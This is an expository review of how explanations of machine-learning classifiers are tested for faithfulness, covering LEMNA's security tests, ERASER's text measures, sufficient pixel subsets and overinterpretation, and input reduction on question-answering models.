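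The NeurIPS reviewers of Guo and colleagues' paper mostly questioned the mathematics. One thought it was a strong assumption that a single regression could approximate the network's behaviour around an image. Another found that the paper defined the prior distribution of the coefficients in two inconsistent ways and left several settings unspecified. The same reviewer doubted that the sampling procedure would easily explore a 784-dimensional space, and found it hard to see how the explanations followed from the statistical model. The third reviewer called the modifications to the model "very ad-hoc".

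These objections affect whether others could reproduce the patterns, but they matter less to the tests, which depend on which pixels the method lists, not how it found them. None of the reviewers asked about the random baseline. The first reviewer misread PCR, the abbreviation for positive classification rate, as principal component regression, an unrelated statistical technique. That reviewer also described the removal test as replacing important pixels with random values, although the researchers report blanking them.

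### LEMNA's three tests

The other 2018 study, *LEMNA* by Guo, Mu and colleagues, moved the tests from pictures to computer security. It explained two kinds of classifier. The first decides whether a PDF file is malicious from 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript. The second reads a compiled program as a sequence of up to 200 bytes and finds where each function, or self-contained routine, begins. Finding these starting points is an early step in working out what an unfamiliar program does. The second classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the bytes in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. The researchers trained four versions of it, one for each of the compiler's optimisation levels.

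LEMNA explains one input at a time. Like LIME, it starts from variants of the input with random features switched off, 500 in this study. It fits six linear regressions to the classifier's outputs instead of one, and explains the input with the best-fitting one. A constraint called the fused lasso keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features close together:

sum over j = 2, …, M of |β_j − β_(j−1)| ≤ S.

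Here β_j is the coefficient of feature j and M is the number of features. A small S forces adjacent features to have similar coefficients, which suits bytes that form one instruction. In a review that calls a vacuum cleaner "not worth the price", a small S lets LEMNA flag the whole phrase instead of only "not". The researchers set S to 0.0001 for program code. For PDF features, whose order has no meaning, they set it to 10,000, which effectively removes the constraint.

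The paper calls its removal, transplant and keep-only tests the feature deduction test, the feature augmentation test and the synthetic test.

```
for each test input x, which the classifier labels y:
    F  = the k features that the explanation ranks highest
    t1 = x, with the features in F set to zero             (removal)
    r  = a random input with a different label
    t2 = r, with the features in F given their values in x (transplant)
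    t3 = the features in F as in x, all others random      (keep-only)
    run the classifier on t1, t2 and t3

for each of the three tests:
    positive classification rate = share of samples labelled y
```

The rate should be low for t1 and high for t2 and t3. The researchers ran the procedure with LEMNA's features, LIME's features, and k randomly chosen features.

Zeroing the top five bytes, 2.5% of a full sequence, lowered the function detectors' rate to 25% or less, and zeroing 35 bytes brought it almost to zero. Transplanting five features changed the label of 75% of the PDF files. In the keep-only test, samples with five of the original features kept the label 85% to 90% of the time. LEMNA beat LIME and random selection by a wide margin in all three tests. For PDF files, LIME did no better than random selection. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the sparse features, which make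 the classifier's output change abruptly, so it is hard to approximate with one linear model.

The rate in each test needs to be compared with a different baseline, which is the rate for an explanation that flags no features. In the removal test, the sample would be the original input, so the baseline is 100%. In the transplant test, it would be an unaltered input with another label, so the baseline is zero. In the keep-only test, it would be pure noise. If the classifier labels a fraction q of such noise malicious, the rate is q for malicious files and 1 − q for harmless ones. Half of the PDF files were malicious, so the baseline averages 50% whatever the value of q. A transplant rate of 75% is therefore a stronger result than a keep-only rate of 85%, because it is 75 points above its baseline rather than 35.

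*LEMNA*'s tests soon became standard. *PhilaeX* (2022) uses the removal and transplant tests, with the positive classification rate, to evaluate explanations of PDF malware detectors. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) already describes all three tests as traditional. Its version of the keep-only test places the flagged pixels in an all-black image and subtracts the score of the black image alone to correct for the model's starting score.

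The researchers also tried to use the explanations to repair the classifiers. For each misclassified input, they found the five features to which LEMNA attributed the error, replaced them with random values, and added several such copies to the training data. After retraining, the PDF classifier missed 10 malicious files instead of 28 and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones instead of 13. Unlike the other tests, this one had no control using randomly chosen features, so the improvement may not support the explanations. The errors appear to come from the same test set used to measure the improvement. Each added copy differed from a misclassified test file in at most five of 135 features and had the correct label, so retraining might have fixed many of the errors whichever five features the researchers had randomised.

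### An independent comparison

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, put LEMNA and five other methods through a removal test on four security systems. One was a close copy of LEMNA's PDF classifier. Two detect malicious Android apps, one from a list of properties (Drebin+) and the other from the program code (DAMD). VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in source code. The measure, which they call descriptive accuracy, is the classifier's remaining score for the original class c after the k most relevant features are gone:

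DA_k(x) = f(x | x_1 = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c.

They plotted this score as k increased and took the area under the curve. A smaller area means the score fell faster, which is better. The table shows four of the six methods. Integrated gradients, the best overall, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Unlike the other three, it needs access to the inside of the network.

| Method | Drebin+ | PDF files | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
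|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |

LEMNA ranked behind LIME on all four systems. The result for PDF files contradicts the 2018 study, where LIME had been no better than random selection. Here it was clearly ahead of LEMNA. Both teams used 500 variants per explanation, but Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three regressions instead of six, and their PDF classifier had two hidden layers of 200 units instead of three smaller ones. The number of regressions is unlikely to be the reason, because cutting it from six to four in the original study changed the rates by less than a quarter of a point, though that study tested this only on the function detector. A poor choice of LIME's own settings in either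 study could also have made it look worse or better than it is.

Neither ranking is final, but the independent result deserves more weight on whether LEMNA is generally better than LIME, because a method's developers usually know how to get the best from it and may spend less effort on its rivals. The independent result is weaker evidence on whether LEMNA beats chance, because Warnecke and colleagues included no random baseline. On DAMD, an area of 0.983 means the score barely moved, and random features might have done just as well. *SoK* (2022), a later survey of explanations in computer security, based its LEMNA implementation on Warnecke and colleagues' code, so any flaw in that code could also affect later results.

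Warnecke and colleagues also ran each method three times on the same inputs. For PDF files, LEMNA's top ten features overlapped by an average of 30% between runs, and LIME's by 45%. For DAMD, where they compared the top 50 features, LEMNA's overlap was below 2%. The lists differ because both methods rely on random variants of the input. A removal test evaluates the list from one run, and a user who runs LEMNA again will get a different, untested list. If several quite different lists passed, that would suggest that the classifier has many interchangeable clues and that passing does not single out one correct explanation.

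Some labels are almost impossible to change by removing features. An Android app is malicious because of a few features, such as permission to send text messages, and harmless mostly because it lacks them, so deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. In Drebin+, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their random variants change label. Warnecke and colleagues regard 5% as roughly the minimum for a usable explanation from methods such as LIME and LEMNA. The removal test is limited too, because most harmless apps will keep their label whichever features an explanation flags, so good and bad explanations will get similar results. A transplant test would work better, since adding a suspicious permission can change the label.

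The analysis of the PDF classifier also suggests a tougher baseline than random selection. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones, and features that count it dominated the explanations of malicious files. Such features can be found by comparing the two sets of files, without running the classifier. If five features chosen this way changed as many labels as LEMNA's five, beating random selection would be little evidence of LEMNA's ability to explain a particular file.

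### The same tests for words

For text, the usual versions of the removal and keep-only tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. The two measures compare confidence instead of counting labels:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here x is the full text, r is the set of flagged words, x \ r is the text without them, and m(·)_j is the model's confidence in j, the class it chose for the full text. Suppose a model calls a review positive with 0.90 confidence. Its confidence is 0.30 without the flagged words and 0.85 with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a low score means the flagged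 words suffice.

Confidence is a finer measure than the positive classification rate, which would not change if confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class task. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They computed the same averages for ten random rankings of the words. The table gives results for three datasets. The task for movie reviews is to classify each as positive or negative. For FEVER, it is to decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim, and for e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Attention" ranks words by the weights that the network computes when it combines them.

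| Dataset and measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Movie reviews, sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

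Attention's sufficiency scores on FEVER (0.122) and movie reviews (0.097) are close, but they need to be compared with the scores for random words in the last column. Random words also scored 0.122 on FEVER, so by this measure attention did no better than chance there. On movie reviews random words scored 0.330, so attention did find words that mattered. On e-SNLI attention did worse than chance. LIME beat the random ranking in every row, often by a lot. The e-SNLI scores are rough, however, because its texts average only 16 words, and 5% of 16 is less than one word.

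A fourth dataset, Evidence Inference, consists of full articles about medical trials, and the task is to predict what effect a treatment had. The gradient method's sufficiency score was −0.138, which means that the model was more confident with only the flagged words than with the whole article. Random words also scored below zero, at −0.026, so the gradient method's result is less impressive than it looks. The model performed poorly, and its confidence apparently depended little on having most of the article.

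Evidence Inference also shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness unusually clearly. Attention's agreement with the words people marked was 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random, so deleting the words it picked out affected the model no more than deleting words at random.

Both measures are still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models, and Sun matches the random baseline to the number of words that the explanations flag. But the removal test can fail even with a random baseline. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a standard removal score sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. They attribute this to off-distribution inputs,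 since a classifier may change its label because of the gaps left by removal, wherever they are.

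## The smallest set of pixels that keeps a label

Instead of testing the features that an explanation flags, researchers can search for the smallest set of features that keeps the label and offer that set as the explanation. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search of this kind. They call a set of features S a sufficient input subset of the input x if no feature in it is superfluous and

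f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f is the classifier's confidence in the label, τ is a threshold such as 0.90, and x_S is the input with everything outside S masked. Masking a pixel means replacing it with its average value over the dataset. Replacing pixels with zeros instead affected predictions more, which makes zeros a less neutral fill.

A subset found this way passes the keep-only test by construction, so passing is not evidence that the subset explains the classifier's decision. The search shows that these pixels are enough to make the classifier confident, but not that the classifier relied on them when given the whole image.

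### Masking pixels and putting them back

Even a small image has too many subsets of pixels to test them all, so the search is greedy. It masks pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest, until all are masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

Suppose an image has five pixels, A to E, and τ is 0.90. With all five masked, the confidence is 0.10. Pixel A adds 0.45, B adds 0.37 and E adds 0.02. C and D together add 0.02, but either of them without the other subtracts 0.08.

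| Visible pixels | Confidence | Confidence after masking each pixel | Masked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 0.96 | A 0.51, B 0.59, C 0.86, D 0.86, E 0.94 | E |
| A B C D | 0.94 | A 0.49, B 0.57, C 0.84, D 0.84 | C (tied with D) |
| A B D | 0.84 | A 0.39, B 0.47, D 0.92 | D |
| A B | 0.92 | A 0.47, B 0.55 | B |
| A | 0.55 | A 0.10 | A |

On the way back, A alone gives 0.55, and A with B gives 0.92, so the search returns A and B.

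The third row shows why the search has to run to the end. Removing C lowered the confidence below 0.90, but it recovered after D was removed too. A search that stopped at the first failure would have returned four pixels instead of two. Carter and colleagues found such dips on MNIST digits.

They also prove that masking any one of the result's pixels would take the confidence below τ, but the result may not be the smallest sufficient subset. Suppose a sixth pixel, F, can give a confidence of 0.95 by itself, and the classifier's output is the higher of this and the confidence from the other five. Masking F in the full image leaves the confidence at 0.96, because the other five already give that. The search therefore discards F first and again returns A and B, although F alone would have been enough. The full procedure would still find F, because it then masks A and B and searches the remaining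 pixels, repeating this until those left no longer reach the threshold.

If the fully masked image already reaches the threshold, the search returns nothing. This protects against one problem with keep-only tests, that the classifier may give the label by default, at least when it does so in response to this fill.

### A faster search for photographs

The five-pixel search takes 15 runs of the classifier (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs, and a photograph of 299 by 299 takes about 4 billion. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers made the search practical for photographs with two approximations. First, they differentiate the confidence with respect to the mask to estimate, for every pixel at once, how masking it would change the confidence. Second, they mask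 100 pixels at a time, choosing those estimated to lower the confidence least, then recalculate and repeat. This takes about 900 gradient calculations instead of 4 billion runs, and a batch of 32 photographs takes one or two minutes.

The subset alone must still reach the threshold, but it can be larger than necessary. If the toy search removed pixels in pairs, it would mask E and C first, then D and B, and finally A. It would then add them back in reverse order. A alone would give 0.55, and A, B and D would give 0.84, both below the threshold, so the subset would need all five pixels. The excess is presumably much smaller when the search removes blocks of 100 out of 89,401 pixels.

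The order in which pixels are removed also differs from their ranking in a saliency map. Carter and colleagues found that in the network Inception v3, the pixels with the highest saliency were often removed first. A pixel can strongly affect the output and still be unnecessary if the other pixels are enough to keep the label.

### Fifty-one pixels out of 1,024

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier treats parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people as strong evidence for a class. The images in their experiments differ from most adversarial inputs because the visible pixels keep their original colours and the rest are masked.

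They first tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as ships, birds and frogs. With a threshold of 99%, the average sufficient subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. To compare subsets of the same size across images, they then kept only the last 5% of pixels to be masked (51 pixels) and measured accuracy on the test set. They also trained and tested new networks on such subsets.

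| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

Accuracy is about the same in the first two columns because the search tries to preserve whatever label the network gave the full image, right or wrong. It is more surprising that 51 pixels are enough to preserve the label. The networks were even slightly more confident on these pixels than on the full images, by an average of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

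People had trouble classifying these subsets. Four participants each classified 100 images, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30% and 50%. The networks had classified all of the original images correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants' average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on the full images.

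Most of the gap between 19.2% and more than 92% may come from the search tailoring each subset to one particular network, rather than from a difference between people and machines. Other networks also did badly on these subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. These scores are much closer to the human score than to the first ResNet18's. The comparison is rough, because the human test used subsets from earlier builds of the networks and only images that were easy for those networks.

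The human test also lacks a random baseline. Any 51 pixels scattered over a small picture are hard to read, even if they all lie on the ship. The low score confirms that people cannot use the subsets to classify images, but it does not show that the pixels come from irrelevant parts of the image.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the gradient search and Inception v3. On average, 9.14% of a photograph was enough for 90% confidence. That is about 8,200 pixels, eight times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 picture. The share ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Many of the selected pixels were outside the object. The subset for a pizza was mostly the rim of the plate and the table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the selected pixels were concentrated along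 the borders.

### What the retrained networks learned

The networks might just be overconfident about strange inputs, as earlier ones were about noise. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels. If those pixels carried no real information about the classes, the new networks could not learn from them to classify unseen subsets correctly. On CIFAR-10, the new networks did nearly as well as networks trained on full images. Carter and colleagues concluded that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, and that a classifier can rely on these patterns and still score well on the benchmark.

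The experiment has a weakness, however, because the first network's answer determined which pixels remained. There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so the choice alone could encode the label. The results for mixed pairs of networks suggest that it did. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested ResNet20 on subsets selected with ResNet18, it scored 94.88%, which is better than it does on full images and almost the same as ResNet18's own score. ResNet18 dropped to 92.53% on subsets selected with ResNet20. In both cases the new network performed about as well as the one that had selected the pixels, as it would if it had learned to infer the first network's answers from the choice of pixels.

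If the choice of pixels reveals the label, a new network first has to learn how the pixels encode it, which would also explain why the same subsets transfer so badly without retraining. Carter and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the dataset, which contains many different patterns that a network might learn to use. If they are right, two ResNet18s trained on the same images happened to learn largely different patterns. Both explanations could be true, and the retraining experiment can't distinguish between them.

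On ImageNet, new Inception v3 networks reached 71.37% accuracy when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, and 64.53% with a random 10%. When a label counted as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses, the random pixels did better, with 85.36% against 83.73%. Most of the retrained networks' accuracy therefore does not depend on the search. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that a random tenth of them still shows roughly what is in it.

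The same figures show a problem with random baselines in general. The original Inception v3, trained on full photographs, scored 73.87% on the selected 10% of pixels and only 0.75% on a random 10%. Yet the random pixels clearly contained enough information for a network trained on them. The 0.75% therefore measures how poorly the original network classifies scattered pixels, and the 10% scores on CIFAR-10 presumably do too. Beating such a baseline shows that the search found pixels the network could classify, but not necessarily that it found the important parts of the image.

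### Ensembles and hidden pixels as remedies

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 95.17% for a single network. The other was input dropout, which hides a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy to 94.15% on the original test set but raised it from 75.08% to 80.35% on a version with blur, noise and other damage. Both remedies also made the sufficient subsets larger, which they took as a sign of less overinterpretation.

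The gain on damaged images is useful whatever the explanation. The larger subsets are weaker evidence that the ensemble relies on more meaningful content. Carter and colleagues inferred this because people classified larger subsets more accurately, but people would do better with more of almost any pixels, and the human test was not repeated on the ensemble's subsets. An ensemble is confident only when several of its members are, and the members respond to different pixels, so its subsets would be larger even if the pixels each member needed were as meaningless as before.

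The size of a sufficient subset also depends on how a network scales its confidence. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy, without changing any labels. After scaling, the average sufficient subset at 99% confidence grew from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image for ResNet18 and from 2.18% to 8.26% for VGG16, although only 23 test images still reached 99% with VGG16. A larger subset doesn't necessarily mean a more sensible network, because scaling doesn't change the features the network detects.

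Comparing images within each network avoids some of these difficulties. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made those subsets larger. They took this to suggest that reliance on a few odd pixels contributes to real errors.

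### Whether a faithful explanation should look like nonsense

Carter and colleagues argue from these results that if a few meaningless pixels are enough for a correct label, a network may rely on those pixels alone. In that case, a method that describes the network faithfully "should output these nonsensical rationales", and a method designed to produce maps that match human expectations will mislead its users. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to these networks only if they rely on the selected pixels when given a whole image, which the search does not test.

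The selected pixels can depend heavily on how the search is run. ResNet20's 5% subsets were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that ties were the cause, because their program always chose between equally dispensable pixels in the same order. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the confidences, the concentration moved towards the centre. The band along the bottom therefore came from the program and did not show which part of the image ResNet20 relies on.

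Carter and colleagues also ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10, removing one pixel at a time. It found subsets with many pixels near the edges, unlike those the original search had found for the same type of network. They reply that both kinds of subset are sufficient, because they checked each one against the network, and that both look meaningless to people. This supports their claim that these networks can be confident about very little, but it doesn't show which subset, if either, explains the label of the full image. The difference between the searches also casts doubt on the border effect on ImageNet, where only the gradient search was fast enough to use. The selection of pixels from the plate and the sky may be due as much to that search as to Inception v3.

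The most serious challenge comes from *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022). Chefer and colleagues ran the gradient search on a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. But they searched for pixels that supported labels chosen at random. They paired each of four ImageNet photographs with each of five labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "black widow". In all 20 combinations, the search found a subset of the photograph's pixels to which the classifier assigned the random label with more than 90% confidence.

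It is implausible that the classifier detected a shovel in all four photographs. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the search can work like an adversarial attack, by hiding pixels instead of changing them, and that a sufficient subset need not contain the pixels behind the original decision. Four photographs are a small sample, and the network is of a different type from those in the main experiments. Still, the result suggests that running the same search for a wrong label would be a better control than using random pixels. If it takes many more pixels to support "shovel" than the original label, there is some reason to think the original subset is special. But if the numbers are similar, the subset is little evidence of why the classifier chose its label.

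### Newer networks and other searches

The human and retraining experiments used convolutional networks. Nobody appears to have repeated them in 2025 or 2026 on vision transformers or on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Carter and colleagues applied their gradient search to a vision transformer, but they show only one example of the results, and it looks as meaningless as the others.

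Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) came closest to a replication in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They looked for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of 15 networks, six of them transformers. Their search method, ReX, covers large blocks of the image, then divides the useful ones into smaller blocks. The average set ranged from 5% of the image for a large modern convolutional network to 25% for one of the older Inception networks, with the transformers between 5.4% and 15.6%. Sets for different networks overlapped little, as on CIFAR-10. But misclassified images had larger sets than correctly classified ones, by 2.6% of the image's area, the opposite of what Carter and colleagues found. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Kelly and colleagues only required the label to remain the network's top prediction, at any confidence.

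Despite that lower requirement, their sets for Inception V3 averaged 23.9% of the image, while the gradient search needed only 9.14% to reach 90% confidence. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the two copies of the network were trained and in the photographs used, since Carter and colleagues used only photographs that the network already classified with at least 90% confidence. The rest probably comes from the freedom to choose pixels anywhere in the image, which gives a search many more chances to find a combination that happens to work.

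Restricting the search also gives more recognisable results. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) selects whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, and for photographs of cats it found sets that contained eyes or ears. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) selects single pixels but rotates, shifts, crops and blurs the image during the search, so the selection has to remain sufficient under these changes. The resulting masks mostly follow the outlines of objects. With 10% of the pixels visible and the rest filled in from their surroundings, two vision transformers gave the target class average probabilities of 74.2% and 76.3%.

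These masks are also fairly reproducible. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search from different random starts, the masks for the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. Between a vision transformer and a convolutional network, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.33. At least for this search, then, the differences between networks are real and not just effects of the random start. A combination of pixels that stops working when the image shifts slightly is a poor candidate for what the network relies on in ordinary photographs, even if, as Carter and colleagues might object, ruling out such combinations hides some of the network's real weaknesses. The original subsets therefore probably look meaningless partly because of how the search chose them.

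*DD-CAM* (2026) also finds sufficient sets for vision transformers, where removing any single element would make the set insufficient. It selects from the patch representations just before the network's last block, where each one already contains information from the other patches. A small sufficient set at that stage therefore does not imply that the same patches of the photograph would be enough on their own.

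For vision-language models, the closest evidence comes from tests that mask a region chosen in advance, and the results are mixed. In *DocAttriBench* (2026), which asks questions about scanned documents, hiding the relevant passage made the correct answer less likely in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while keeping only that passage did no harm. For chest X-rays, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that 247 of 352 correct answers from Gemma-4-26B stayed the same when the relevant region was masked. The model's average confidence was 99.7% in those answers and 97.9% in the ones that changed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers with more than 99% confidence that also stayed the same without the relevant region.

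When a visual question answering model stays confident without the relevant pixels, its behavior resembles overinterpretation, but the model may be answering from the wording of the question. A search for the smallest sufficient subset of the input would therefore have to mask words as well as pixels.

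## The fewest words that keep an answer

A search over words has far fewer chances to succeed by accident than a search over pixels. An eleven-word question has 2,048 subsets, only 55 of which contain exactly two words. Feng and colleagues searched such subsets with a procedure they call input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the words an explanation ranks lowest as long as the answer stays the same. If the ranking is right, the words left should be the important ones.

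### Deleting the least important word

Input reduction gives each word a score based on how much confidence the model loses when that word is removed. It deletes the lowest-scoring word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats until the next deletion would change the answer. Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients to save time, and found that the estimates led to the same deletions as the exact scores.

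Always deleting the lowest-ranked word can lead to a dead end, where every further deletion changes the answer even though a shorter text would have kept it. A beam search reduces this risk by following several orders of deletion at once. It considers up to five of the lowest-ranked words at each step, but only three when six words are left and one when four are left. Input reduction requires only that the answer remain the model's first choice, whereas the pixel search of Carter and colleagues sets a minimum confidence.

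The researchers used three tasks with two inputs each, and shortened only one input per task. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, it answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question.

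The models gave the same answers with an average of 2.27 words left in a SQuAD question, 1.50 in an SNLI sentence and 2.30 in a VQA question. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. For example, the SQuAD model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" was left.

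### A question without its team

The question about the Broncos' practice site shows the whole process. The model's answer has two confidence scores because the model predicts the first and last words of the answer separately.

| Question | Confidence (first word, last word) | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
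| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

According to the paragraph, the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Even without the team's name in the question, the model answers "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9 until "Where" is removed.

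The model may have matched "practice" in the question with "practiced at" in the paragraph, which leads to Stanford without a team name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would have tested this. An unchanged answer would have shown that the model ignored the team name even in the full question. Deleting the name can't show this, because a model might use the name when it is there and guess when it is missing.

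### What people made of the fragments

Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments still made sense to people, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the fragments. Workers also compared each fragment with a version cut at random to the same length, and chose the one they preferred.

| Task | Human score, original | Human score, fragment | Preferred fragment to random cut |
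|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The others are percentages correct. The researchers selected only examples that the model got right in both versions, so the drop in the human scores is more informative than the gap between people and the model.

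The drop is large on SQuAD and VQA, but the SNLI results are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments lack the information to support any label, yet people still identified 60.60% of the contradictions, and their score on neutral pairs hardly changed. They may have tended to choose "neutral" or "contradiction" whenever a sentence made no sense, which would also explain why they did worse than chance on entailments.

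Some fragments make sense but don't support the model's answer. One premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the model labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction. It gave the word "dancing" alone the same label with a confidence of 0.706, even though the premise describes dancing.

The near-even preferences show that the fragments looked almost random to people, except on VQA, but not how the model would have responded to random cuts. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) tested this on a newer model, BERT. On SQuAD, BERT scored 87.74 on full questions and the same on fragments, which are chosen to preserve its predictions. It scored only 26.42 on random cuts of the same length, so its performance depended heavily on which words were kept.

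### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

Feng and colleagues attribute the loss of "Broncos" to the model's overconfidence, not to the explanation, which was accurate about the word's small effect. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability on normal questions, but it doesn't train the model to have low confidence on fragments. Input reduction therefore turns a valid question step by step into a rubbish example, much like the noise images that earlier classifiers labelled with high confidence.

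Confidence tends to grow late in training, but versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data gave similar results, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Part of the behaviour comes from the task, because the model had to choose some part of the paragraph and could not mark a question as unanswerable. It therefore had to answer "Where did practice Super?", but its confidence of 0.9 was still a fault.

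The second cause they give is shifting importance scores. In a question about which company won a free advertisement through a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step. Deleting "QuickBooks", the least important word at that point, made "advertisement" the least important word at the third step.

Such a shift can occur even when the model is working properly. Suppose a classifier labels "superb, wonderful film" positive, and either adjective alone is enough for that label. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so both score near zero. Once "superb" is gone, "wonderful" becomes the most important word. Each score is correct for the text it was calculated on, but the scores for the full text don't predict the effect of deleting both adjectives.

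Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A heat map suggests that the model adds up separate contributions from the words, which is misleading when the words interact. Deleting a single word can also fail to reveal a problem that appears only after several deletions. They therefore defend the first ranking as an answer to a narrow question but warn against using it as a full account of the decision.

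### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the problem, training on the fragments should reduce it. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model to maximise

sum over full examples of log f(y | x) + λ × sum over fragments of H(f(y | x̃)).

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer y for the full example x, and x̃ is a fragment. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The first term rewards correct answers to full examples, the second rewards uncertainty about fragments, and λ sets the balance between them.

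| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41% | 78.03% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71% | 85.72% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61% | 61.54% |

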